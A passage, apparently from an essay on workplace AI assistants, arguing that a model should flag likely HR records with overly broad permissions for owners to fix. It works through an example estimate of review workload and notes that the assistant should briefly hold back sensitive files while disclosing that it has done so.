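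If the assistant held a file back, the mistaken permission would stay in place, as it does when a firm hides a site from Copilot. The firm would also lose the chance that someone sees the file in an answer and reports it.

A better use of the model is to help report suspicious permissions to the people who can correct them. The model would recognise HR records, which models do well, and ordinary software would then check whether the whole company can open them. This avoids relying on the model to work out who should have access to each record, which Thornton and colleagues found models do badly.

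The model also judges each file once instead of judging every question. Suppose 20,000 of the firm's files are open to all staff and 200 of them are HR records. If the model recognises 95 percent of the HR records and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other files, the owners receive 586 reports:

200 × 0.95 + 19,800 × 0.02 = 586

At a minute each, that is about ten hours of work in total, compared with 125 hours a day for the filter if all its errors were wrong refusals. These rates are invented, and the firm should measure its own on a sample. Thornton and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, a similar division of work in which a model drafts descriptions of documents, a responsible person approves who may read them, and ordinary software enforces the decision.

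There is still a case for holding back a few kinds of file, such as salary lists and medical records, while the owner considers a report. The assistant should tell the employee that it has left something out and whom to ask, without naming the file. The hold should end after a day or two, once the owner has restricted access to the file or confirmed that everyone may read it.
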